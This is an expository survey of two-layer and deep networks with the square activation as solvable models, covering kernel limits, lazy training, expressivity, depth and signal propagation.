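# Quadratic-activation multilayer perceptrons as solvable models in deep-learning theory

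## Wide networks, kernels and the need for solvable examples

A quadratic-activation multilayer perceptron is a neural network in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z². Engineers rarely use the square in working systems, and most practical networks apply a function such as tanh or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). Theorists like the quadratic model because they can derive exact formulas for quantities that they can only approximate or simulate in other networks. They use it to check general claims about how width and training affect what a network does.

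A multilayer perceptron takes an input vector x with d entries and passes it through a sequence of layers. The smallest version with any hidden units is the two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of m units and one output. Hidden unit j computes a weighted input, its preactivation,

z_j(x) = b_j + Σ_k W_jk x_k,

and applies an activation function σ to it. The output layer then adds up the results with weights of its own:

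f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j σ(z_j(x)).

The number m is the width. Deeper networks repeat the hidden step, and each layer takes the previous layer's activated values as input.

Theory usually assumes that the weights W and v and the biases b are drawn independently before training from Gaussians with mean zero. The biases have variance C_b. The weights have variance C_W divided by the number of units that feed the layer, so C_W/d for W and C_W/m for v. Without that division, the output would grow with the width, since it is a sum of m terms.

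Training adjusts all these parameters to fit n examples (x_μ, y_μ). The usual loss in this literature is the squared error, L = ½ Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − y_μ)². Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers L fastest, and gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps. L is a non-convex function of the parameters and may have many minima and saddle points, which is the main reason exact statements about trained networks are scarce.

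### Random networks as Gaussian processes

One way to get exact statements is to let the width go to infinity. At initialisation the output f(x) is a sum of m independent random terms, each with a variance proportional to 1/m. By the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as m grows. The same argument works for the outputs at several inputs together, and a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process. Its covariance function, the kernel K, determines everything about it:

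K(x, x′) = C_b + C_W · E[σ(z(x)) σ(z(x′))].

Here z(x) and z(x′) are the preactivations of a single hidden unit at the two inputs. They are Gaussian, with covariance C_b + C_W (x·x′)/d. For a two-layer network, the formula for K holds at every width, but the output distribution becomes Gaussian only in the infinite-width limit.

Radford Neal made this argument for one hidden layer in the 1990s. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to any depth by applying the formula once per layer, with the kernel of one layer supplying the covariances for the next. They also used the kernel to make predictions. If the random networks serve as a Bayesian prior, the average prediction at a new input x after seeing the data is

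k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

where K now stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs, k(x) for the covariances between x and those inputs, and s² for the variance of the label noise. No gradient descent takes place. On two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, these predictions were competitive with fully connected networks that Lee and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, and often better. The trained networks also came closer to the kernel's accuracy as they widened.

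### Training and the tangent kernel

The Gaussian process describes networks that nobody has trained. To describe training, it helps to follow the output of the network instead of its parameters. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the squared error changes the output at any input x at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) (f(x_μ) − y_μ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p),

where the second sum runs over all parameters θ_p. The function Θ is the tangent kernel. It measures how far a gradient step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x. The equation is true for a network of any size, but at finite width Θ depends on the random starting point and drifts as the parameters move.

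Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers widen, Θ converges to a deterministic function at initialisation and stays constant during training. The equation for f therefore becomes linear. The training errors split along the eigenvectors of the n × n matrix of values Θ(x_μ, x_ν), and the component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). Training a very wide network is then the same as a kernel method, an older and better understood technique. Intuitively, each of the m units contributes a share of order 1/√m to the output, so a tiny change in every unit adds up to a large change in the total.

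To obtain a finite limit, Jacot and colleagues put the factor 1/√m in front of the weights and give the weights variance 1. This produces the same random functions as weights of variance 1/m, but it rescales the derivatives and so changes how fast each layer learns. Their theorems also assume a Lipschitz activation, meaning one whose slope is bounded. The square function z² does not satisfy this assumption because its slope, 2z, is unbounded, but they remark that their smoothness assumptions do not seem strictly necessary. For a two-layer quadratic network, Θ has a limit at initialisation because it is an average of m independent terms with finite mean.

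A second, real gap is that the tangent kernel guarantees that training reaches zero error only if the kernel is positive definite. Jacot and colleagues prove that it is, for inputs on a sphere, only when the activation is not a polynomial. A polynomial network of fixed depth computes polynomials of limited degree, so it cannot fit every possible set of labels on a large enough dataset.

### Lazy training and feature learning

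Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, asked how much of this depends on width at all. They compared a model with its first-order expansion around the initial parameters θ₀,

f̄(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

and defined lazy training as the situation in which the two follow nearly the same path until training stops. The linearised model can still be a nonlinear function of x. But its features, the derivatives ∇f(x; θ₀), remain as the random initialisation left them. In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden units change and adapt to the task.

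For the squared error, training is lazy when

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f₀ is the initial output, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters at the start. A small κ means that the loss falls substantially before the derivatives have had time to change. Width does not appear in the formula. If the initial output is zero and one multiplies the model by a large constant α, κ falls like 1/α, so a small network can be lazy too.

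Chizat and colleagues bound κ by a constant times m^(−1/2) + 1/(m·a(m)) for a two-layer network in which the sum over hidden units has a prefactor a(m) and its terms average to zero at initialisation. The random initialisation described above corresponds to a(m) = 1/√m, so both terms of the bound vanish as m grows. With a(m) = 1/m, the second term does not shrink, and the hidden units keep moving at any width. Infinite width therefore prevents feature learning only with the standard 1/√m scaling.

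Lazy training tends to reduce accuracy. In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a student network on labels from a small teacher network with three ReLU units. As the student widened, its test error became high with the 1/√m scaling but stayed near zero with 1/m. They also trained two widened convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10. Trained normally, these reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy, while their linearised versions reached 61.7% and 56.7%. Some of that gap comes from optimisation, because the linearised networks classified only about 61% and 55% of their own training images correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to bad conditioning. Another group had obtained 77.4% from a specially designed linearised network, but this is still well below 90%, and older methods with fixed features had already reached 82% to 84%.

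This seems to conflict with the finding of Lee and colleagues that a fixed kernel can match trained networks. The most likely explanation is that their networks were fully connected, and fully connected networks may gain less from learning features on these images than convolutional networks do.

The kernel picture also ignores the effects of finite width. In a network of a few hundred units, the outputs are not exactly Gaussian, and the tangent kernel varies with the random initialization and changes during training. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (Yaida, 2019) starts from the Gaussian process and adds corrections in powers of the inverse width 1/m, much as physicists start from non-interacting particles and add interactions as corrections. Checking these corrections, or tracking hidden units as they learn features, requires a network simple enough to solve.

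### Linear networks and the square function

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable settings in deep learning to the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model of magnetism in physics. It counts these settings among the main evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. Its first example is the deep linear network, in which σ(z) = z.

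Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed how much such a network can teach. With one hidden layer and several outputs it computes W₂W₁x, a product of two weight matrices. They assumed inputs with uncorrelated entries of equal variance and split the correlation between inputs and targets into independent modes, each with a strength s. From suitable starting weights the modes do not interact, and the strength u that the network has acquired in a mode obeys

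τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If u starts at a small value ε, it stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and levels off at s. The time to come within ε of s is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode of twice the strength takes roughly half as long. These plateaus and sudden drops in error also occur in nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a tanh network on the same task, though they cautioned that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

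The training of a linear network is nonlinear, and its hidden units learn. But the function it learns is still linear, however many layers it has, so it cannot compute the product x₁x₂.

The square is the simplest nonlinear polynomial. It removes this limitation because the square of a weighted sum of inputs contains the products of all pairs of inputs. Without biases, a two-layer quadratic network computes f(x) = xᵀSx for a symmetric d × d matrix S, which corresponds to the product W₂W₁ in the linear case. However, a network with a single hidden layer can compute only quadratic functions.

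The square's other advantage is that its Gaussian averages are easy to compute. The kernel K and the limiting tangent kernel consist of Gaussian averages of products of σ and its derivative. For ReLU, the two-input average in K has a closed formula. For a general activation, Lee and colleagues integrate numerically and store the results in a table. The leading corrections at finite width involve averages over up to four inputs, which are even harder to compute. For polynomial activations such as the square, Wick's theorem gives all these averages exactly.

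The rule is Wick's theorem, which mathematicians also credit to Isserlis. Let z₁, …, z_q be jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances K_ij = E[z_i z_j]. If q is odd, the average of the product z₁z₂⋯z_q is zero. If q is even, one lists every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs in each division, and adds up the results. For four variables there are three divisions:

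E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] = K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃.

The variables may coincide. If all four are the same z with variance K, each term equals K², and so

E[z⁴] = 3K².

A unit that squares its preactivation therefore has mean output K, mean squared output 3K² and variance 3K² − K² = 2K². Higher powers need more pairings, 15 for z⁶ and 105 for z⁸, but the calculation still takes only counting and multiplication. Yaida points out that the method suits any polynomial activation. Squaring needs fewer pairings than higher-degree activations do. For example, the fourth moment of a unit's output takes 105 pairings for z² and 10,395 for z³.

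### How the model came into use

The first motive for studying the model was computational. *An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2013) introduced a layer-by-layer training method for deep networks whose nodes are quadratic functions of their inputs. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) studied the activation σ(z) = z² itself. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every network with threshold, sigmoid or ReLU units, even if the algorithm may output a network of a different design. Quadratic networks of constant depth can be learned efficiently because a network with t layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 2ᵗ, and fitting a polynomial is a linear problem in its coefficients. The hardness returns once the depth grows like log d. For two layers,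 the 2014 paper also gives a more practical algorithm that adds one unit at a time by solving an eigenvalue problem.

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers turned to the loss landscape, the shape of L as a function of the weights. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, and separately Du and Lee, found conditions under which a quadratic network has no spurious minima (local minima worse than the global one), typically that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) and *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) then examined when the minimum found by training on data from a quadratic teacher also matches the teacher's function. Gamarnik and colleagues justify the model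 by arguing that stacked quadratic layers can approximate sigmoid networks and that the square is the second-order approximation to a general activation. This is reasonable for small preactivations but gives little support for applying the results to ReLU, which has a kink at zero. In the same period, Yaida used a two-layer quadratic network without bias as the worked example for his finite-width calculation.

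The most recent phase concerns networks whose width m is comparable to their input dimension d. Earlier theory mostly let m grow with d fixed (the kernel limit), or kept m fixed while d and the number of samples n grew together. When m grows in proportion to d, the number of weights grows like d², and learning them requires about that many samples. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui et al., 2023) concluded that kernel methods are optimal as long as n grows only in proportion to d, and that neural networks outperform them once n is of order d². It left the theory of the second regime open. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani et al., 2024) solved this problem for the square activation, with a formula for the lowest test error that any method can achieve.

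The next papers studied training. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) analysed stochastic gradient descent with fresh samples at each step, and *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) analysed gradient flow on a fixed data set. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) worked out how the test error of the best-fitting network changes with width and sample size. A heuristic analysis of the same regime, in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), covers general activations, not only the quadratic one, in networks with one or two hidden layers. The activation enters this analysis through a single threshold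 that determines which features can be learned from the available data.

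## What a quadratic network without bias can compute

Take the two-layer network of the previous section, set every bias to zero and let σ(z) = z². Write w_j for the input weights of hidden unit j, which form row j of W, and a_j for its output weight (v_j in the general formula). The network computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j (w_j·x)².

The number w_j·x equals both w_jᵀx and xᵀw_j, so its square is xᵀw_j w_jᵀx. Here w_j w_jᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row k and column l is the product of the kth and lth weights. Pulling x out of the sum gives

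f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = Σ_j a_j w_j w_jᵀ.

S is symmetric because every term in the sum is. Two sets of weights with the same S give the same output on every input.

For example, let d = 2 and m = 2, with w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (1, −1), a₁ = ¼ and a₂ = −¼. The matrix w₁w₁ᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and w₂w₂ᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so S = ¼(w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ) has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The network therefore computes f(x) = ½x₁x₂ + ½x₂x₁ = x₁x₂, which a linear network cannot compute.

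For any nonzero t, the weights w₁ = (t, 1/t) and w₂ = (t, −1/t) also produce x₁x₂, so no amount of data on f could reveal t. With any power as the activation, one can reorder the units or rescale them, which for the square means multiplying w_j by c and dividing a_j by c². *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) shows that the square also allows a family of additional transformations, which has dimension m(m−1)/2 for m units and dimension 1 in the example. When all output weights are equal, these transformations are rotations that mix the hidden units. For this reason, Martin and colleagues set out to recover the teacher's matrix rather than its individual weight vectors.

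### Symmetry and scaling

At any width, the function is homogeneous of degree two, meaning f(cx) = c²f(x) for every real c. It is therefore even, f(−x) = f(x), and f(0) = 0.

Evenness can severely limit what a network can approximate. If the target on the interval from −1 to 1 is x, an even function takes the same value at 1 and −1, where the target takes the values 1 and −1, so its error is at least 1 at one of them. A network that always outputs zero has a maximum error of 1, so no even function has a smaller one. Evenness matters little for images with nonnegative pixel values, because the negative of an image never occurs as an input. Homogeneity still applies, so doubling the brightness of an image multiplies every output by four.

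### Rank and dimension

Each matrix w_j w_jᵀ has rank one (or zero, if w_j = 0), so S has rank at most m. Conversely, by the spectral theorem, any symmetric S of rank q is a sum of q terms λ_k u_k u_kᵀ, so a network with w_k = u_k and a_k = λ_k computes xᵀSx. A width-m network with one output and free output weights can therefore compute the forms xᵀSx with S of rank at most m, and no others.

The function x₁² + x₂² + x₃² has the identity as its matrix, which has rank three. *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses it as its smallest example of a function that no width-two network can represent exactly, even with complex weights. With three inputs, a width-two network can represent the function with matrix S only if det S = 0.

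A count of free parameters gives the size of the function space. For m ≤ d, the symmetric matrices of rank at most m form a set of dimension

md − m(m−1)/2.

With d = 3 and m = 2, this dimension is 5, although the network has eight weights. Rescaling the two units accounts for two of the three missing dimensions, and the mixing of units described above accounts for the third. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) proposed this dimension as a measure of expressive power in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. They also found 5 by computer, and 6 for the same architecture with the activation z³. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) uses the term defect for the amount by which the dimension falls below the number of weights minus the number of rescalings.

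At m = d the formula gives d(d+1)/2, the number of independent entries of a symmetric matrix. That is 55 for d = 10 and 307,720 for images of 784 pixels. With one output and free output weights, adding units beyond d doesn't let the network compute any new functions. At d = 10, a network of 100 units has 1,100 weights but only 55 degrees of freedom. Width beyond d still affects the distribution of functions that random networks compute and how training proceeds.

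Arjevani and colleagues distinguish the width at which the reachable set attains full dimension from the width at which it contains every function of the given degree. The square is unusual in that both widths equal d. For z³ with two inputs, for example, two units already give full dimension but reach only cubics with a single real root, and the rest require a third unit.

The signs of the output weights limit which quadratic forms the network can represent. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, fix every a_j at 1, as do Gamarnik and colleagues. Then f(x) = ‖Wx‖² and S = WᵀW, which is positive semidefinite, so the output is never negative. If m ≥ d, the network can represent every positive semidefinite form, because any such S has a square root that can serve as W. It can represent no other forms, as *The Nuclear Route*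 (2025) notes for a centred version of this model. For example, it cannot represent x₁x₂ at any width, because the matrix of that form has eigenvalues ½ and −½.

The same argument applies to fixed output weights of both signs. S has no more positive eigenvalues than there are positive output weights, and no more negative eigenvalues than negative output weights. Representing every symmetric matrix therefore takes d units of each sign, so m ≥ 2d. Gamarnik and colleagues point out that Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee make this assumption when they fit arbitrary labels.

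A network with several outputs can also make use of more width. Output k has its own matrix S_k, but all these matrices are combinations of the same m rank-one matrices. Kileel and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs. It has ten weights, and the three quadratic functions have nine coefficients between them. The reachable set has dimension only 8, because three combinations of two squares are always linearly dependent. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (Dao and Rodriguez, 2026) shows that d(d+1)/2 units are enough to compute any quadratic forms, whatever the number of outputs, since that many squares can span them all. Widening a classifier with ten outputs can therefore keep adding functions well past m = d.

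### The effect of a bias

With a bias b_j, a hidden unit computes

(w_j·x + b_j)² = (w_j·x)² + 2b_j w_j·x + b_j².

Adding a bias gives the network's output a linear term and a constant, so the output is no longer even or homogeneous. The bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so everything above holds with d + 1 in place of d. The dimension of the function space becomes (d+1)(d+2)/2, which for 784 pixels is 308,505, only 785 more than without bias.

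The gain is small in dimension but large in kind. Without bias, no quadratic layer can pass its input on unchanged, because copying is an odd function. With bias, two units can do it:

x = ¼(x + 1)² − ¼(x − 1)².

Zero bias therefore gives the narrowest class of functions. It also gives the simplest algebra, because one matrix S replaces a matrix, a vector and a constant, and the kernel has fewer terms.

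Much of the recent literature uses a centred activation, which subtracts from (w_j·x)² its average over random inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs this average is ‖w_j‖², so the output becomes xᵀSx − tr S. S determines the constant tr S, so centring adds no freedom. The function stays even, but f(cx) = c²f(x) no longer holds.

### Depth

A second quadratic layer squares weighted sums of quadratic forms, so the output of a network with two hidden layers is Σ_i a_i (xᵀS_i x)², a polynomial of degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L hidden layers give a polynomial of degree 2^L. Without bias, every term has exactly that degree, and f(cx) = c^(2^L) f(x). At L = 6 the degree is 64, and scaling the input up by 10% multiplies the output by about 446.

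The space of such polynomials grows much faster than the number of weights. For ten inputs, it has 55 dimensions with one hidden layer, 715 with two and 24,310 with three. Kileel and colleagues prove that the reachable set has dimension at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. With ten inputs, one output and three hidden layers of equal width, each layer therefore needs at least 109 units for the set to attain full dimension. They call an architecture filling if its reachable set has full dimension, and show that doubling every hidden width of a filling architecture lets it represent every polynomial in the space.

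For two inputs and one output, Dao and Rodriguez determined all the smallest filling architectures with up to six hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Degree | Coefficients | Smallest hidden widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 65 | 13 different arrangements |

Kileel and colleagues computed examples of this kind in 2019. In every example the widths rose and then fell, as is common in network design, and they conjectured that this always happens. Dao and Rodriguez disproved the conjecture with the hidden widths 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4. They chose integer weights and computed, modulo the prime 101, the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the 65 coefficients with respect to the weights. The rank was 65, and since reduction modulo a prime can only lower a rank, the architecture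 is filling. Removing one unit from any layer leaves at most 63 dimensions, so no smaller version is filling. The other 12 arrangements with six hidden layers rise and then fall, and the conjecture is true for every power when there are one or two hidden layers.

Narrow layers set a harder limit. A filling architecture needs at least d units in its first hidden layer because a narrower one, with any activation, retains fewer than d linear combinations of the inputs. Kileel and colleagues also show that a layer of 2d − 2 units at a given position prevents a sufficiently deep architecture from filling the space, however wide its other layers are.

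Results for high powers can fail for the square. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that for large powers the map from weights to functions degenerates exactly when some unit is inactive or has input weights proportional to those of another unit. Where the map degenerates, small weight changes can move the function in fewer directions than usual. For one hidden layer of three units and a single output, the theorem requires a power above 54. For the square, the map can degenerate even when all units are active and no two are proportional. With three inputs, the units x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)² meet both conditions, but the map degenerates there because S has rank two where rank three is possible.

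### Polynomials and universal approximation

By the classical universal approximation theorem, networks with one hidden layer, biases and unlimited width can approximate every continuous function on a closed bounded region to any accuracy if and only if the activation is not a polynomial (restated in Kidger and Lyons, 2019, *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*). ReLU and tanh meet this condition, and the result extends to any fixed number of hidden layers.

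A quadratic network of fixed depth L cannot approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well, because it computes only polynomials of degree at most 2^L. These polynomials form a finite-dimensional space, so a function outside that space cannot be a limit of functions inside it. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) notes that only polynomial activations restrict a network in this way.

The function |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 shows the size of the effect. Two ReLU units compute it exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A quadratic network with one hidden layer and no bias can only compute multiples of x². The multiple that best approximates |x| is about 1.21x², with a maximum error of 0.207. With biases, the best approximation is x² + 1/8, with a maximum error of 0.125. Adding units reduces neither error.

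Without biases, ReLU and tanh networks are not universal either. A ReLU network then satisfies f(cx) = cf(x) for every positive c, and a tanh network computes only odd functions.

Depth can make up for the limits of the square activation if the network has biases. Livni and colleagues showed how to replace a sigmoid network with a quadratic one. Two quadratic units can multiply two numbers, using the formula for x₁x₂ above, and repeated squaring reaches high powers in few layers. Together, these operations build a polynomial that approximates the sigmoid on a bounded interval, and a block of quadratic layers that computes this polynomial replaces each sigmoid unit. If the sigmoid network has t layers, the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most B, and the permitted error is ε, then the size grows by a factor of roughly tB + B log(1/ε), and the depth only by the logarithm of that factor.

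Kidger and Lyons kept the width fixed and let the depth grow. They proved that quadratic networks with biases can approximate any continuous function if each hidden layer has d + p + 1 units, where p is the number of outputs. Ten inputs and one output need 12 units. Most of the units only carry the inputs forward. One unit can do this approximately, because

((hx + 1)² − 1)/(2h) = x + hx²/2,

which approaches x as h shrinks. The remaining units assemble a polynomial one multiplication at a time. Kidger and Lyons give no estimate of the depth that a given accuracy requires.

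Both constructions copy values from layer to layer, which a quadratic network without bias can do only if one of its inputs is constant. The result on sigmoid networks therefore depends on both depth and biases. Du and Lee, like Gamarnik and colleagues, cite this result in favour of the two-layer model, which has neither.

A narrow function class can still be adequate if the inputs are informative. Livni and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to detect pedestrians in 100,000 image patches, using hand-designed descriptors of local edge directions as inputs. Networks with the square activation did slightly better than ReLU networks. This was a single task, and the descriptors supplied some of the features that hidden layers would otherwise have to learn.

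### Quadratic neurons

Some papers use similar names for a different model, in which each unit computes a quadratic function of its inputs and then applies an ordinary activation. Fan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Expressivity and Trainability of Quadratic Networks*, define such a unit as

σ((w·x + b)(u·x + b′) + Σ_k s_k x_k² + c),

where σ is ReLU and w, u and s are three separate weight vectors. Its output is only piecewise polynomial, so the matrix S no longer describes the network. Universal approximation also returns. Frischauf, Scherzer and Shi (2021), in *Approximation properties of shallow quadratic neural networks and clustering applications*, prove it for one hidden layer of units that apply a suitable non-polynomial activation to a quadratic function.

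Fan and colleagues compare their networks of quadratic neurons with quadratic-activation networks by the dimension that Kileel and colleagues introduced, and find a higher value for their own. This is unsurprising, since each of their units has about three times as many weights. They also argue that the individual neurons of a network with polynomial activation still have piecewise linear decision boundaries. That is true of a single z² unit, whose boundary is a pair of parallel hyperplanes, but a network of two such units can have the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 as its boundary. A single z² unit can also compute the exclusive-or of two bits, since (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Fan and colleagues cite this ability as an advantage of their quadratic neuron over an ordinary neuron, which lacks it.

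## Random quadratic networks at infinite width

The matrix S describes the functions a quadratic network can compute. Random weights make some of these functions more likely than others, and at infinite width the kernel K determines those probabilities. For the quadratic activation, Wick's theorem gives K exactly, layer by layer.

With zero bias, the preactivations of the first hidden layer at two inputs x and y have covariance C_W(x·y)/d. Let K be the covariance in any layer and K′ the covariance in the next. Then

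K′(x, y) = C_W E[z(x)² z(y)²].

The average contains four Gaussian factors: z(x) twice and z(y) twice. One way of pairing them matches the two copies of z(x) with each other and the two copies of z(y) with each other, which gives K(x,x)K(y,y). The other two ways match each z(x) with a z(y), and each gives K(x,y)². Therefore

K′(x, y) = C_W [K(x,x) K(y,y) + 2K(x,y)²].

For a network with one hidden layer, this means

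K(x, y) = (C_W³/d²) [‖x‖²‖y‖² + 2(x·y)²].

The same result describes the random matrix S. At infinite width,

S = (C_W^(3/2)/d) (gI + G),

where g is a standard Gaussian number, I is the identity and G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1 off the diagonal and 2 on it. The term gI adds the same random amount to the output at every input of a given length. It exists because squares are never negative, so every hidden unit has a positive average output, and g comes from the sum of the random output weights. As a result, even two perpendicular inputs have outputs with correlation 1/3. The kernel also inherits the dimension limit of S: on more than d(d+1)/2 inputs, its matrix of values is singular.

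### How the size of the signal changes with depth

For a single input, all three pairings give K², so the recursion becomes

K′ = 3C_W K².

The recursion K′ = 3C_W K² has fixed points at K = 0 and K = 1/(3C_W). The slope of the right-hand side is 6C_W K, which equals 2 at the nonzero fixed point, so each layer doubles a small deviation from it. Yaida uses C_W = 1/3 in his quadratic examples, which puts the nonzero fixed point at 1 and reduces the recursion to K′ = K². Starting from K = 1.1, the next five values are 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1. Starting from 0.9, they are 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03.

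The recursion has an exact solution. If K₁ is the value in the first hidden layer, the value in layer ℓ is

K_ℓ = (3C_W K₁)^(2^(ℓ−1)) / (3C_W).

The exponent doubles with each layer, so the growth or decay is faster than exponential. After ten layers, a starting value of 1.1 becomes about 2 × 10⁴², and 0.9 becomes about 10⁻⁴⁷.

Only inputs with ‖x‖² = d/(3C_W²) start exactly at the fixed point. Changing C_W changes this length, but no C_W puts inputs of two different lengths at the fixed point. At finite width, the signal drifts away from the fixed point even when the input has the right length, because the random weights shift the signal slightly in each layer and later layers amplify the shift.

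The instability arises because the square is homogeneous, which makes K′ proportional to K². For a general power z^p, Yaida finds that K′ is proportional to K^p, so the slope at the nonzero fixed point is p. Replacing z² with max(0, z)² halves K′, but the slope at the nonzero fixed point is still 2. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) discusses a family of activations with closed-form kernels that includes max(0, z)².

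### How depth changes the correlation between inputs

Let c be the correlation between the preactivations at x and y, that is, K(x,y) divided by the square root of K(x,x)K(y,y). In the first hidden layer, c is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Dividing the two-input recursion by the single-input one gives

c′ = (1 + 2c²)/3.

C_W and the input lengths cancel, so this formula holds even when the signal explodes or vanishes. Its fixed points are c = 1 and c = 1/2. The slope is 4c/3, which is 4/3 at c = 1 and 2/3 at c = 1/2, so c = 1 is unstable and c = 1/2 is stable. Any pair with c strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 1/2. Opposite inputs, with c = −1, reach correlation 1 in one step because the square is even.

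The table compares this with ReLU. *Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2019) gives the ReLU recursion c′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π, where cos θ = c.

| Steps | Square, from 0.9 | Square, from 0 | ReLU, from 0.9 | ReLU, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
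| 3 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

After ten quadratic steps, two inputs that began 26 degrees apart have nearly the same correlation as two that began at right angles. A Gaussian process uses these correlations to weight the training examples when it predicts at a new input, so its predictions get worse as the differences between correlations disappear. Suppose that the signal has the same size for all inputs, the labels contain no noise and every correlation has reached 1/2. The network can still fit its training data, but it cannot generalise from one input to another. It predicts the same value, the average of the n training labels times n/(n + 1), at every new input except the negatives of training inputs.

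Other activations share this problem. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that a kernel at a fixed point of its recursion contains no information about the training data, which makes learning infeasible. The limit differs for ReLU, where all correlations approach 1. Tsuchida and colleagues show that random functions from a very deep ReLU network look like constant multiples of ‖x‖, whereas those from a deep quadratic network keep a component that varies independently across inputs.

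### Critical initialisation

Theorists call the study of these recursions signal propagation. Its main practical use, according to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), is to design random initialisations under which signals neither explode nor vanish with depth. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, state two conditions for such a critical initialisation. Both concern small deviations around a fixed point of K:

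χ∥ = (C_W/K) E[z σ(z) σ′(z)] = 1 and χ⊥ = C_W E[σ′(z)²] = 1.

One layer multiplies a small deviation in K by χ∥ and the squared distance between two nearby inputs of equal length by χ⊥. In a critical network, neither the deviation nor the distance grows or shrinks exponentially with depth.

For ReLU, both numbers equal C_W/2 at every K. The standard Kaiming initialisation, with C_W = 2 and zero bias, keeps K constant across layers for inputs of every length. Correlations still drift towards 1, but slowly, with 1 − c falling like 1/ℓ² in deep layers. For tanh, the critical values are C_W = 1 and C_b = 0. The signal then shrinks slowly, with K close to 1/(2ℓ) in deep layers, and to leading order the network preserves the angle between nearby inputs of equal length.

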